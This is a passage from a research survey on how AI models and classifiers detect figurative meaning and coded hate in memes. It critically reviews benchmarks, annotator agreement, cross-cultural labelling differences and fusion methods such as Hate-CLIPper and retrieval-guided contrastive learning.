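GPT-4o was nearly as good as people at picking out the relevant facts but far worse at saying what the meme was for. The percentages fit a test with 47 questions on overall meaning, of which people got 46 right and GPT-4o 28. On background knowledge, they fit 54 questions, of which GPT-4o got only three fewer right than people. Missing knowledge therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the gap on these memes. However, recognising a fact in a list is easier than recalling it unprompted, and people also did rather badly on the background questions.

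The question-writing process also favoured people over the models. The team kept replacing the wrong options with harder ones as long as Qwen2-VL, one of the tested models, could pick the right answer. People then checked the questions, and the team discarded those on which the checkers disagreed with the answer key.

Training on the benchmark raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL from 38.1% to 69.8%. Nguyen and colleagues then read a sample of its remaining errors. The model often mistook the tone of a meme for its attitude to the target, for example by reading hostility into a meme that praised someone but had dark imagery. Irony and sarcasm made this worse. The model also overlooked targets that the meme never shows, which matters for hateful memes, as they often leave the target implicit.

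In a second version of the questions, the team sometimes replaced the correct answer with "none of the above". On questions with one right answer, the trained model's accuracy fell from 95.9% to 67.6% when the team made this replacement. The model tended to choose an option with the right target but the wrong attitude. It had apparently been picking the most plausible option, which is easier than knowing what the meme means.

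More recent models have narrowed the gap on a related task. In *MetaphorVU*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) chose 860 metaphorical clips from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, and removed the sound and subtitles. Models had to write what things in each video stood for. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 by comparing it with one written by human annotators. Its scores correlated at 0.85 with those of human judges.

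GPT-4o averaged 56.8, GPT-5 63.7 and Gemini 3 Pro 63.8, while people averaged 83.4 on a sample of 100 videos. The models came closest to people on videos that convey their meaning through colour, lighting and composition, where GPT-5 scored 76.3 and people 87.5. They were much further behind when viewers had to infer a cause from two successive shots, where GPT-5 scored 45.0 and people 72.0.

Li and colleagues counted the reasoning errors of two models, Gemini 3 Pro and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. Misrecognised objects made up 10.7% of Gemini's errors and 13.5% of Qwen's. In another 62% and 56%, the model recognised what was there but made no connection to an underlying idea, or only a superficial one. In the remaining 28% and 30%, it made a wrong connection.

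Of the results in this group of studies, these counts come closest to directly supporting the literal-matching claim, and they conflict with the finding that most bad explanations of memes came from misreading the picture. The difference could come from the models, since Gemini 3 Pro is far stronger than anything Zhou and colleagues tested. It could also come from the choice of videos. The team used Gemini 3 Pro to check that each video matched an interpretation based on viewers' comments, which may have removed videos that are hard for a model to recognise. Every video in the set is also metaphorical, so a model could not make the mistake of finding a metaphor where there was none.

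### When models prefer the literal answer

In *ViMU*, Li and Wang (2026) found that models leaned towards literal readings in a test where a literal answer was available. They gave 16 models 588 short videos from platforms such as YouTube, Bilibili and TikTok. For each video, a model had to explain the intended meaning in its own words and say which parts of the video supported that meaning. It then had to choose the rhetorical devices and the social attitudes involved, each from a list of five broad categories.

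The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, averaged 46.9% across the four tasks. Scores varied widely between tasks. GPT-5.2 scored highest at explaining videos in its own words, with 73.2%, but got only 16.6% for choosing the rhetorical devices. GPT-5.4-mini got 66.2% and 4.2% on the same two tasks. The newest models tested date from March 2026, and stronger ones have come out since.

Many models chose the category "literal or direct" too often and the category for implicit or coded social messages too rarely. Among the attitude categories, most models overused the general one for emotion and underused the one for signals of identity or ideology. The underused categories would concern a moderator most.

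Zhou and colleagues found the opposite, and the form of the question may explain the difference. They asked whether a named type of figurative meaning was present, and the models tended to say yes, whereas Li and Wang offered the literal reading as one of five options, and the models tended to choose it. GPT-5-mini's answers on H-VLI also changed sharply with the number of options. If a model's preference for literal or figurative readings depends on how the question is asked, neither result shows whether it understands figurative meaning, and the free explanations are the better evidence.

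The models may also have understood many of the videos but sorted them differently from the answer key, which GPT-5.4 drafted from frames and transcripts before human experts validated the final dataset. However, adding guidance about the categories to the prompt hardly changed the models' preferences, which counts against this explanation. A language model graded the free explanations, so a fluent but general answer may earn partial credit without identifying the exact point.

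### How far people agree with each other

All these scores depend on taking the annotators' answer as correct, but people often disagree about figurative meaning. Three FigMemes researchers labelled every meme, and the majority decided the answer. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

A rough calculation shows how much this limits the scores. Suppose that two annotators each apply a label to a share p of the memes, with a kappa of κ. If one of them has applied the label to a meme, the probability that the other has too is

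p + κ(1 − p)

About 20% of the memes in FigMemes carry the irony label, and κ for irony is 0.42. When one annotator sees irony, the probability that the other agrees is therefore 0.20 + 0.42 × 0.80, or about 0.54. This is also the F1 that one annotator would get if the other's labels were the answer key. The average over the six types is about 0.51.

The best classifier of 2022 scored 0.48 on FigMemes, so it may not have been far behind a person. This comparison is approximate because the single kappa may not hold for each type of figurative language, and a new person would probably agree somewhat more often with the majority of three annotators than with one annotator. Still, the score doesn't mean that the classifier misunderstood half of the memes, and perfect agreement with these labels would not be a sensible goal.

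Some of the over-reading that Zhou and colleagues found may also be reasonable disagreement with the annotators. Two Memotion 2 memes are labeled "not sarcastic", but Gemma-27B called one of them sarcastic and Qwen-72B the other, and both human raters found the models' explanations convincing. Such disagreements seem unlikely to account for most of the extra labels, since the models assigned about three times as many labels as the annotators did, but they make the exact size of the bias uncertain.

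Annotators can reach better agreement. In *M3UCD*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues labelled 15,345 combinations of picture and text from social media, advertising, search engines and art. Their annotators were graduate students who first trained on the theory of metaphor, and the team revised the guidelines during a pilot. Between groups of annotators, kappa was about 0.85 on whether an item contains a metaphor and at least 0.93 on sarcasm. The material may have made agreement easier, because advertisers want everyone to understand them, while someone posting on 4chan may be happy to confuse outsiders. Agreement within one trained group is also weak evidence of how readers from other cultures would understand the same picture.

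Even when labels are consistent, a program can score well by always answering "yes". It would get an F1 of 0.77 on the M3UCD test set, where 1,937 of the 3,069 items contain a metaphor.

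## Tests that depend on cultural knowledge

Readers can work out a metaphor such as the skunk meme, but they have to be told what a code means. Suppose a hate group adopted the teapot as its badge. A photograph of a teapot with the words "good morning, friends" would then be a greeting among members, and an outsider could not tell this from the meme alone.

A model that reasons well should therefore understand most metaphors but will still miss any code it has never seen. Error counts tend to combine these two kinds of failure. Chowdhury and colleagues, for example, put subtle stereotypes, cultural in-jokes and coded language into one error category.

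### Supplying the missing fact

To find out whether a model got a meme wrong because it lacked cultural knowledge or because it couldn't interpret the meme, researchers can add the relevant fact (such as "some extremists use the teapot as a badge") and ask again. If the model now gets the meme right, it probably lacked the fact or failed to recall it. Asking the model what a teapot can stand for, without showing the meme, helps distinguish between these two causes. If the model still gets the meme wrong, it probably misread the picture or couldn't apply the fact.

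The added sentence also suggests that something is wrong with the meme, and a model might answer "hateful" for that reason alone. The experiment therefore needs a control that adds an irrelevant fact, such as the meaning of a badge that doesn't appear in the picture.

| Meme alone | With the right fact | With an irrelevant fact | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | Caught | Missed | The model lacked the fact or didn't recall it |
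| Missed | Missed | Missed | The model misread the picture or couldn't apply the fact |
| Missed | Caught | Caught | The hint made the model suspicious |

*CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar control on written scene descriptions instead of memes. Each of its 10,709 descriptions contains something, such as a symbol or gesture, that looks ordinary in most places but has a harmful meaning in one of six world regions. A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, rated every scene from 0 to 10 for a named kind of harm. Its average rating rose from 6.92 with no cultural instructions to 7.74 when the prompt asked it to judge as an anthropologist from the right region and described that region's history and social norms. On 2,648 prompts whose harm is obvious without local knowledge, the cultural instructions made almost no difference.

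For the East Asian scenes, the team then kept the anthropologist and changed only the regional description. The average was 7.67 with the East Asian description, 7.45 with none and 7.16 with the European one. If the instructions had merely made the model more suspicious, the European description should have worked as well as the East Asian one.

The right knowledge added only 0.22 points, though, compared with an average gap of 0.82 across all six regions. Much of the remaining difference may come from the anthropologist's instructions, which told the model to look for hidden meanings. The regional descriptions also didn't explain the particular symbol in each scene, so the experiment tested general background knowledge rather than knowledge of what the symbol meant.

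### Which hate symbols open models recognise

In *From Meme to Threat*, Ma, Shen and colleagues came closer to the missing-fact test with real hateful memes. They took 34 memes from a database of hate symbols run by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that fights antisemitism. The memes belong to five families, each built around one character or symbol. They added five memes so recent that the models had probably not seen them in training.

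Seven open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters answered 25 questions about each meme, covering what it shows, its cultural background and the emotions it conveys. The five older model families answered every question again with the meme's name in the prompt. Three of the researchers rated each answer from 1 to 5 for informativeness and for soundness (accuracy and consistency). The table gives the average soundness for LLaVA-13B, which scored highest on that measure.

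| Memes | Without the name | With the name |
|---|---|---|
| Antisemitic caricature | 4.19 | 4.17 |
| Cartoon face, racist versions | 4.50 | 4.60 |
| Cartoon animal, racist versions | 4.17 | 4.21 |
| Haircut that refers to a mass murderer | 3.20 | 4.29 |
| Costumed character | 3.93 | 3.85 |
| Newly emerged memes | 3.83 | |

The name made a large difference only for the haircut. Without it, one model described the drawing as a shield with a white onion. Adding the name raised soundness by about one point in five of the seven models. These models evidently had some information about the symbol but didn't retrieve it from the picture alone. However, the name the team supplied includes the murderer's name, so a model could have answered without using the picture. Pairing the name with an unrelated picture would have tested for this.

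The other two models, both versions of InstructBLIP, gave less informative answers when they had the names, because they tended to repeat the name instead of answering the question.

Ma and colleagues conclude that open models generally understand hateful memes well, but their rating scale makes this hard to accept. In their example of the scale, an answer that read a meme literally and missed its hateful background got 4 for soundness and 3 for informativeness. LLaVA-13B averaged 4.07 for soundness over all the memes without names, about what a model could earn with accurate literal descriptions. Its average of 3.86 for informativeness is better evidence that it went beyond literal description.

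Many of the questions also gave away part of the answer. One asked which community the picture negatively stereotypes, and another asked how the caricature reinforces harmful norms. The models did best on questions about cultural context, perhaps partly for this reason. They sometimes called openly antisemitic or racist memes playful or satirical.

### Background knowledge and meme templates

M-QUEST tests background knowledge separately from the other steps in understanding a meme. De Giorgis and colleagues wrote 609 multiple-choice questions about 307 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset. About half cover whether and how a meme is toxic, and the rest cover nine other dimensions, including background knowledge and the creator's intent.

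Three Qwen models were by far the best of the eight open models tested. They answered only 80% to 87% of the toxicity questions correctly, compared with about 95% of the questions on the nine other dimensions. They were also relatively weak on intent, whereas several of the best models answered all or nearly all the background questions correctly. Similarly, on MemeQA, GPT-4o came close to people on background knowledge but was far behind them on what the meme's author meant.

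However, this is weak evidence that models know the codes. Qwen3-VL-8B, one of the models tested, drafted the questions from what it identified in each meme, and human judges then removed the bad ones. A code that Qwen3-VL couldn't recognize was therefore unlikely to become a question. There are also only 35 background questions, and the dataset they draw on had lost many coded memes when its creators replaced the original pictures with stock photographs.

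The models' written explanations are more revealing and include two errors that missing facts don't explain. One meme describes separate spaces at a camp as "just for them". Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 read this literally as a sign of inclusion and missed the implied exclusion. Another meme pairs offensive text with an unrelated picture of a small marsupial. The Qwen models invented a connection between the two, often based on how friendly the animal looked.

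Meme templates fall somewhere between metaphor and code. A template is a picture or pattern with its own meaning that people reuse with new words. In a well-known one, a man mistakes a butterfly for a pigeon, and people relabel the man and the butterfly to mock someone who misunderstands something. A newcomer might work that out from the picture, but many templates make sense only to people who have seen them before.

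Bates, Christensen and colleagues (2023), in *A Template Is All You Meme*, collected 5,220 meme templates, with explanations and about 49,500 examples, from the website Know Your Meme. They used CLIP to find the memes in four research datasets that looked most like these templates, then checked the 500 closest matches in each dataset by hand. Between 30% (in MAMI) and 62% (in Memotion 3) of these matches were templates or altered versions of them. The share in a whole dataset is probably lower, since these were the likeliest matches. Still, some apparent reasoning failures on these datasets may come from models not knowing a template.

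Templates can also make a model look better than it is. If the same template appears in both the training and test memes, a classifier may recognise the picture and guess the label without understanding the new text. To prevent this, Bates and colleagues developed a way to split datasets so that each template appears in either the training set or the test set, but not both.

### Disagreement between countries

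A model can also be marked wrong on a meme because of where the people who labelled it live. Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024), in *Multi3Hate*, measured this with 300 memes whose English captions they machine-translated into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. Native speakers corrected the translations, and the team rebuilt the memes with the new text. At least five people from each of the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China labelled every meme in their own language, and the majority decided each country's label.

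On average, two countries agreed on 74% of the memes. The United States and Germany agreed most often (78%), and the United States and India least often (67%). When the team repeatedly drew two groups of five annotations at random from all the countries, the groups agreed on 79%. So most of the disagreement is what any two groups of annotators would have, and culture adds about five percentage points on average. An earlier text-only study, *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023), also found low agreement between culturally distant countries.

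Some of these differences depend on knowing a particular fact. Only the German annotators considered a meme about New Year in Cologne hateful. It alludes to New Year's Eve 2015, which led to about 1,200 criminal complaints in the city, nearly half for sexual offences, and to a dispute over refugee policy.

Seven people with ties to both India and the United States explained why people in the two countries had labelled certain memes differently. About 54% of their explanations concerned social norms or sensitivity towards minorities, and 31% concerned history, politics or stereotypes that the two countries don't share. Only the second group resembles a gap in knowledge. Giving a model more facts about India won't settle how offensive a joke should be before it counts as hate.

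Bui and colleagues then asked five large models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to label the memes. They compared the answers with each country's labels for each of 50 combinations of model, meme language and input format. In 42 of the 50, the model agreed most with the US labels. The table shows GPT-4o's results on the English memes. Its middle column also gives the accuracy of always answering "hateful".

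| Country | Memes that its annotators labelled hateful | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 51% | 75.8% |
| Germany | 59% | 72.2% |
| Mexico | 55% | 69.2% |
| China | 63% | 68.7% |
| India | 60% | 63.1% |

GPT-4o scored 25 points higher on the US labels than a model that always gives the same answer, but only 3 points higher on the Indian ones. A model that matched the US labels perfectly would score only 67% on the Indian ones. Bui and colleagues conclude that the models have a cultural bias towards the United States. A tendency to answer "harmless" could also produce part of this pattern, because the US annotators labelled the fewest memes hateful.

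Writing the prompt in the country's main language brought no significant improvement, and naming the country in the prompt usually lowered agreement with that country's labels slightly. Supplying the meme's words as text did help, because some models struggled to read them from the picture. For the Hindi memes, this raised InternVL2's accuracy on the US labels from 48.4% to 59.1%. Some errors that seem to show a lack of cultural knowledge therefore happen because the model can't read the script.

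### Native memes and translated captions

All the Multi3Hate memes were originally in English. In *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) instead used existing datasets of memes from the cultures themselves, in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish. They wrote the prompt either in English or in the language of the memes. Models received either instructions alone (zero-shot) or one example for each label as well, chosen by native speakers (one-shot). The table shows the average macro-F1 over the six languages.

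| Model | Zero-shot, English prompt | Zero-shot, native prompt | One-shot, English prompt | One-shot, native prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| CogVLM2, English version | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| CogVLM2, Chinese version | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
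| InstructBLIP | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

Wang and colleagues' averages don't support their conclusion that native-language prompts significantly improve detection. Without examples, five of the seven models did worse with native-language prompts. With examples, four did better and three did worse or about the same.

The examples themselves are more promising, since they raised every model's average when the prompt was in the native language. The team considers this a cultural effect, but the examples also helped on the English memes, raising GPT-4o mini from 0.65 to 0.73 and Llama 4 from 0.57 to 0.67. They may have shown the models how each dataset separates hateful memes from harmless ones, rather than teaching them anything about a culture.

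The collapse of the two CogVLM2 models under native prompts looks more like a bias towards one answer than a lack of cultural knowledge. Both scored 0.37 on the German memes and 0.27 on the Bengali ones, the same scores a model would get by always answering "hateful". However, the separately reported error rates don't fit a constant answer, so one of the two sets of figures may be wrong.

Gemini and GPT-4o mini made opposite mistakes on the Arabic memes. With a native-language prompt, Gemini flagged 2% of the harmless memes but missed 54% of the hateful ones. GPT-4o mini missed 7% of the hateful memes but flagged 57% of the harmless ones, up from 22% with an English prompt. Giving it one example for each label lowered the 57% to 10%. According to the team, GPT-4o mini reacted to sensitive Arabic words even where the context was harmless.

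The German results are weak evidence. Gemini's F1 scores and error rates are consistent with a test set of only 19 memes, 11 of them hateful, so its apparent gain from a native prompt, from 0.63 to 0.71, comes from a single meme. The team also cites Multi3Hate as the source of the German set, in which case these memes were also originally in English.

Wang and colleagues tested whether platforms could avoid the language problem by translating everything into English before checking it. They ran each caption through Google Translate and gave each model the translation with the original picture. F1 fell for every model, including the strongest.

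Translating memes into English can cause false alarms. In one Arabic meme, someone complains to a partner, "You made me hate girls". This is a harmless exaggeration in Arabic, but the English version combines "hate" with the name of a group, which led to a false alarm. Translation can also cause misses. Sarcasm in Bengali memes often came out in English as a plain, harmless remark. A model that reads only the English caption can't recover the figurative meaning that translation has removed.

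The experiment probably overstates how much translation hurts performance, because the words on the picture stayed in the original language and the model received two versions of the text that didn't match. Translating the printed words too might make the drop smaller.

### Codes that change after training

Coded meanings also change over time. The ADL describes how extremists take over harmless-looking phrases, symbols and numbers, which lets them deny bad intent. Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe, in *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online*, studied such codes on TikTok and report that many scholars think they are changing rapidly. The codes also cross borders. Two researchers who have followed far-right symbols for eight years found a shared visual vocabulary in the United States, the Netherlands and Germany, according to Worldcrunch. Most of the cross-cultural tests sort memes by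 country, so they can miss that a code depends on group membership.

The meanings of ordinary templates change too. The butterfly template became popular in 2011 and again in April 2018. By June 2018, a version had appeared with a woman in place of the man, which some people read as a story about changing gender. One cartoon animal started out as something like an emoticon and later became a far-right symbol, while other people went on using it to express sadness. A model needs to know both meanings to catch the hateful uses without flagging posts that only express sadness.

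A benchmark score applies only to the codes in use when researchers collected the test. It can go out of date as new codes appear and groups drop old ones.

Few studies measure this directly. *Making FETCH! Happen* (2024), which is about text, found only two earlier studies on detecting dog whistles in English, and both had run only small tests on new dog whistles. One of them, *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024), collected 16,550 examples of 298 dog whistles. In that study, language models could tell coded from ordinary uses of a phrase with the right method, but they were inconsistent at finding and explaining dog whistles on their own.

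Tests often also give the model hints. The prompt in *IYKYK* supplies the word, names the extremist forum it comes from and states that it is in-group language, then asks what it means. A moderation system first has to notice that a word or symbol might be a code.

All seven models that Ma and colleagues tested gave sounder answers about the five new memes than about the much older haircut symbol when its name wasn't given. This is only weak evidence that models can cope with change, because there were so few new memes and the models understood them only in general terms, without connecting them to the background of the people they showed. Since a plain description can earn a soundness score of 4, these results don't show that the models had worked out any coded meaning.

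Because the meanings of coded symbols change, Jang and colleagues fixed their list of symbols before writing the scenes and removed any whose meaning was disputed. This makes their labels more reliable but leaves out symbols that are just acquiring a hateful meaning, which are the ones a model trained earlier is most likely to miss.

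## Changes to how models combine image and text

If a model misses the skunk joke because of how it combines the picture with the words, a better way of combining them should fix the problem. Researchers have tried new ways since 2022, and each attempt also tests that explanation. The test has to keep everything else the same, especially the network that reads the picture and the text, because a method that also uses a stronger image network may score higher for that reason alone.

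### Multiplying picture features by text features

Hate-CLIPper (Kumar and Nandakumar, 2022) keeps CLIP's weights fixed. A small trainable layer adapts each of CLIP's image and text vectors to memes by mapping it to 1,024 new features.

The system then multiplies every picture feature by every text feature. If p is the picture's vector and t the text's, the results fill a 1,024 × 1,024 grid, the feature interaction matrix:

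R(i, j) = pᵢ × tⱼ

A small classifier takes all of these products (about a million) and outputs the probability that the meme is hateful.

A toy version with two features on each side shows why products can help. Suppose that one picture feature measures how much the picture looks like a skunk and the other how much it looks like a snail. The text features measure whether the line compliments someone's smell or their speed. The skunk meme might then give this matrix:

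| | Smell: 0.8 | Speed: 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Skunk: 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Snail: 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The large entry in the top left corner marks the insulting pair. Pairing a snail with a compliment on someone's speed is also insulting and would give a large entry in the bottom right. The other two pairings, a skunk with speed and a snail with smell, are odd but not insulting.

A classifier that adds a score for the picture to a score for the text can't classify all four memes correctly. The two insults' scores always add up to the same total as the two odd memes' scores, because each pair contains each picture and each line once. So the insults can't both score above a threshold while the odd memes both score below it. A classifier with several layers can learn the pairings without multiplying picture and text features, but it has to work them out from a few thousand memes.

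Kumar and Nandakumar also tried a much smaller version that keeps only the diagonal of the matrix, which contains the product of each picture feature and the text feature in the same position. The diagonal sums to the dot product of the two vectors, which is closely related to the similarity score that CLIP was trained to maximise for true pairs. The diagonal is enough in the toy example because the skunk feature shares a position with smell and the snail feature with speed.

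On the 1,000 test memes of the Hateful Memes dataset, the diagonal version had an AUROC of 0.858 and the full matrix 0.851. The best classifier that placed the image and text vectors end to end got 0.838. VisualBERT had scored 0.754 in 2020, so switching to CLIP added about 0.08 and multiplying the features added another 0.02. With this many memes, an AUROC near 0.85 has a standard error of roughly 0.012, so the 0.02 gain is not much larger than chance variation.

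The advantage also depended on the dataset. On a set of propaganda memes, the full matrix beat the joined vectors by about 1.5 points of F1, but the diagonal version did no better than the joined vectors. Neither version helped on memes with Tamil text in Latin letters, which was probably absent from CLIP's training data. When Kumar and Nandakumar replaced CLIP with separately trained image and text networks, AUROC on Hateful Memes fell below 0.59. Products seem to help only when the image and text features already have something in common.

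They also grouped hateful memes by the products that mattered most to the label. The common theme in one group was death, which some memes expressed only in the picture, others expressed only in the text, and two merely hinted at. Grouping these memes together goes beyond matching words to objects, but only a few of the 15 groups had a clear theme.

Even if a model multiplied its skunk and smell features perfectly, the product would also be large for a plain remark about how skunks smell. The model can tell that remark from the insult only if the text features record that the line is about "you" and that it's a compliment, because multiplication can't add information that the two vectors lack.

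### Turning the picture into a word

*Mapping Memes to Words for Multimodal Hateful Meme Classification* (Burbi, Baldrati and colleagues, 2023) presents ISSUES, a system that uses CLIP's text network to combine picture and text. A separate network first converts the picture's vector into a *pseudo-word*, a vector that takes the place of an ordinary word in a sentence. For the skunk meme, the text network would read "a photo of", then the pseudo-word, then "love the way you smell today". This puts the animal and the compliment in one sentence, where a network that understood language well could detect the clash. ISSUES then fuses the sentence's vector with the picture's own vector and classifies the result.

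ISSUES had an AUROC of 0.855 on a separate set of 2,000 Hateful Memes, compared with 0.844 for Hate-CLIPper. When Burbi and colleagues added their changes one at a time, a new fusion network raised AUROC by 0.003, two-stage training by 0.004 and the pseudo-word by 0.005. With the pseudo-word, the model classified three more of the 2,000 memes correctly. A classifier that used only CLIP's image vector reached an AUROC of 0.814, probably because CLIP can read the words printed on the memes, which left little for the pseudo-word to add.

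### Matching patches to words

A third remedy links parts of the picture to particular words. *TOT* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) is aimed at memes that put the name of a nationality over a picture of pigs. A reader has to connect the two to see the insult, even though the word doesn't name anything in the picture.

TOT links the picture to the text using *optimal transport*, a mathematical method for matching two sets as closely as possible overall. It divides the weight of each of the picture's 49 patches among the words, favoring pairs whose features fit well. All of the patches' weight must be assigned and every word must receive its full share, so a word with no literal counterpart in the picture still gets linked to something. TOT updates the features according to these links and then classifies the meme.

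Zhang and colleagues tested TOT on two sets of harmful memes, one about Covid-19 and one about US politics. On the Covid-19 memes, its macro-F1 was 0.859, compared with 0.821 for a version that used ordinary attention instead of optimal transport. TOT classified about 12 more of the 354 test memes correctly than that version did. The gain on the political memes was similar. The researchers did not test TOT on Hateful Memes or any other set with matched harmless versions.

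TOT mistakenly classified one harmless meme as harmful. The meme shows a sheepdog watching sheep on a screen, with text that talks about the dog as if it were a person. Zhang and colleagues note that it resembles memes that dehumanise people. Both kinds of meme link a person with an animal, and TOT apparently failed to distinguish treating an animal as a person from treating a person as an animal. Zhang and colleagues concluded that good alignment is necessary but not sufficient.

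### Pulling near-identical memes apart

In 2023, Mei and colleagues looked for the cause of a classifier's errors in what it learns after combining image and text. They examined the joint vectors that Hate-CLIPper produces for hateful memes and their benign confounders, which are harmless memes that share the picture or the text. In the three examples they show, the cosine similarity between the hateful meme and a harmless version was between 0.70 and 0.91, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way. Hate-CLIPper classified all three hateful memes as harmless. Memes that share a picture or text get similar vectors, which makes the hateful ones hard to separate from the harmless ones.

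Their remedy, *retrieval-guided contrastive learning*, adds a small network on top of the frozen Hate-CLIPper features and trains it to move such memes apart. For every training meme, the program searches the training set for two others:

- the most similar meme with the same label, which serves as the positive example;
- the most similar meme with the opposite label, the *hard negative*, which is often a benign confounder.

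It also uses the memes in the same batch that have the opposite label. With s⁺ for the similarity to the positive example and s⁻ for the similarity to each negative, the loss is

L = −log [ exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + Σ exp(s⁻)) ]

The loss L has the same form as CLIP's loss, but it compares whole memes with each other, and the hatefulness label determines which ones belong together. Training minimises L along with the ordinary classification loss.

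If a hateful meme has s⁺ = 0.80 and its single negative, its harmless twin, has s⁻ = 0.90, the loss is ln(1 + e^0.1), or about 0.74. If training raises s⁺ to 0.90 and lowers s⁻ to −0.80, the loss falls to about 0.17. In the three sets of memes that Mei and colleagues show, training lowered s⁻ to between −0.57 and −1.00, and the classifier then labelled every meme correctly.

Training with retrieved positives and hard negatives raised AUROC on Hateful Memes from 0.855, in a rerun of Hate-CLIPper, to 0.870, and accuracy from 76.0% to 78.8%. The resulting small classifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned Flamingo, a generative model with 80 billion parameters, which had an AUROC of 0.866. Without either the retrieved positives or the hard negatives, AUROC fell back to 0.855, so the gain came from choosing close neighbours.

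The choice of neighbours may also explain why *HateSieve* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) was less accurate than Hate-CLIPper on Hateful Memes, at 73.5%, though the two systems differ in other ways too. HateSieve built its comparison memes instead of searching for existing similar ones. For a harmless version, an image-captioning model wrote a positive caption for each picture, and an image generator drew a new picture from that caption. For a hateful version, HateSieve used the most similar image from a collection of hateful tweets.

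Because Mei and colleagues left the CLIP features unchanged, the features must already have contained the information needed to correct these errors, which came from how the classifier used them. However, few memes were corrected. On 24 confounder memes that the team picked by hand, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 83.3%, which is four more correct answers. Some of the remaining errors were on memes that depend on a subtle facial expression, which the image network doesn't pick up.

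### Results on unseen datasets

The separation this training creates hardly carried over to other memes. When Mei and colleagues trained the system on HarMeme and tested it on Hateful Memes, its AUROC was 0.594, while Hate-CLIPper's was 0.524, barely above chance.

Replacing the classifier with a weighted vote improved the results. The program finds the memes closest to the new one in a labelled collection and predicts its label from theirs, giving closer memes more weight. With the Hateful Memes training set as the collection, AUROC rose to 0.666 without any further training.

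The 2025 version by Mei and colleagues applies the same idea to generative models in two stages. The first fine-tunes the model to answer "hateful" or "benign" and trains a separate small classifier on its internal state. The second freezes the model and uses the contrastive loss to adjust only the small added networks. Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model, reached an AUROC of 0.911 on Hateful Memes, up from 0.863 with ordinary fine-tuning. The first stage alone reached 0.902, so the contrastive stage contributed less than a fifth of the improvement.

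For the test on unseen datasets, Qwen was trained on HarMeme before being tested on Hateful Memes, and on Hateful Memes before being tested on the other five datasets. It classified memes by a vote among their neighbours, which came from the training split of the dataset being tested. The table gives accuracy.

| Test set | Trained on this set | Trained on another set, with the vote | Qwen2-VL-7B, not fine-tuned | GPT-4o |
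|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 82.1% | 69.3% | 63.2% | 65.0% |
| HarMeme | 88.1% | 81.7% | 64.1% | 67.2% |
| MAMI | 79.9% | 75.6% | 58.5% | 62.9% |
| Harm-P | 91.6% | 64.5% | 55.5% | 52.4% |
| MultiOFF | 71.1% | 63.8% | 63.4% | 63.1% |
| PrideMM | 78.1% | 69.3% | 65.3% | 58.0% |

Accuracy averaged 82% on the dataset used for training and 71% on a different one. That is still better than GPT-4o, but the comparison is uneven because the vote uses hundreds or thousands of labelled memes from the target dataset, while GPT-4o saw none. Without those examples, the advantage disappears. Qwen's small classifier, trained on HarMeme, had an AUROC of 0.595 on Hateful Memes, and the model's own "hateful" or "benign" answer had 0.702. The same model had 0.719 without fine-tuning.

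So the improvement on unseen datasets comes from looking up similar labelled memes, and the model may not have learned anything more general about how memes insult people. The model gained most on HarMeme and MAMI, about 17 points over the version without fine-tuning. It gained six points on Hateful Memes, where a meme's closest neighbour can be a nearly identical but harmless meme. Repeated templates may also help the vote among retrieved memes, since a new meme on an old template will have close neighbours.

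Even if looking up examples doesn't improve a model's reasoning, it lets moderators add a few labelled memes to the collection when a group adopts a new symbol, without retraining the model. This supplies missing knowledge, but would do little for a metaphor that appears only once.

### Objects and metaphor

Only one of these remedies directly aimed to recognise metaphor. Zheng, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Multimodal Clue Fusion for Meme Understanding*, argue that a single vector for the whole picture loses the details that metaphors depend on. Their example is a meme about how Italians fight the coronavirus, in which a pizza serves as a face mask. Their system detects individual objects and encodes each one as well as the full picture. It then passes information back and forth between each input, text or picture, and a joint summary of both. Finally, it adds together predictions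 from the text, the picture and their combination, so that either input can still affect the result when the two are barely related.

On the English memes of MET-Meme, the system told metaphorical from literal memes with 87.5% accuracy, compared with 84.0% for the best earlier system. Removing object detection lowered this to 85.4%, and removing the exchange with the joint summary lowered it to 85.0%. When the same system judged whether a meme was offensive, object detection raised its score only from 77.3% to 78.1%, a smaller gain than for metaphor.

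The metaphor score also needs caution because the system receives two human annotations with each meme, one naming the thing the metaphor uses and the other naming what it stands for. These supply most of what a reader has to work out. If the fields are empty for literal memes, they also reveal which memes are metaphorical.

### Adding a caption before combining

*TRACE* (Koushik, Treharne and colleagues, 2026) adds an interpretation to the text before combining it with the picture. One program lists the objects in the picture and another locates them. Two generative models, InternVL2.5-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then each write a caption, instructed to mention any protected group and any stereotype or mockery that the meme implies. A small network scores the meme's own text and the two captions for relevance to hate and selects one. A version of CLIP combines the selected text with the picture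 and classifies the meme.

TRACE reached 80.7% accuracy on Hateful Memes when the team retrained the last four layers of its text network, and 77.4% when they retrained only the last layer. When they instead gave the generated captions to a standard CLIP model and trained only the layers after it, accuracy was 72.0%, below Hate-CLIPper's result without captions. Kumar and Nandakumar had also tried captions in several ways and found no improvement.

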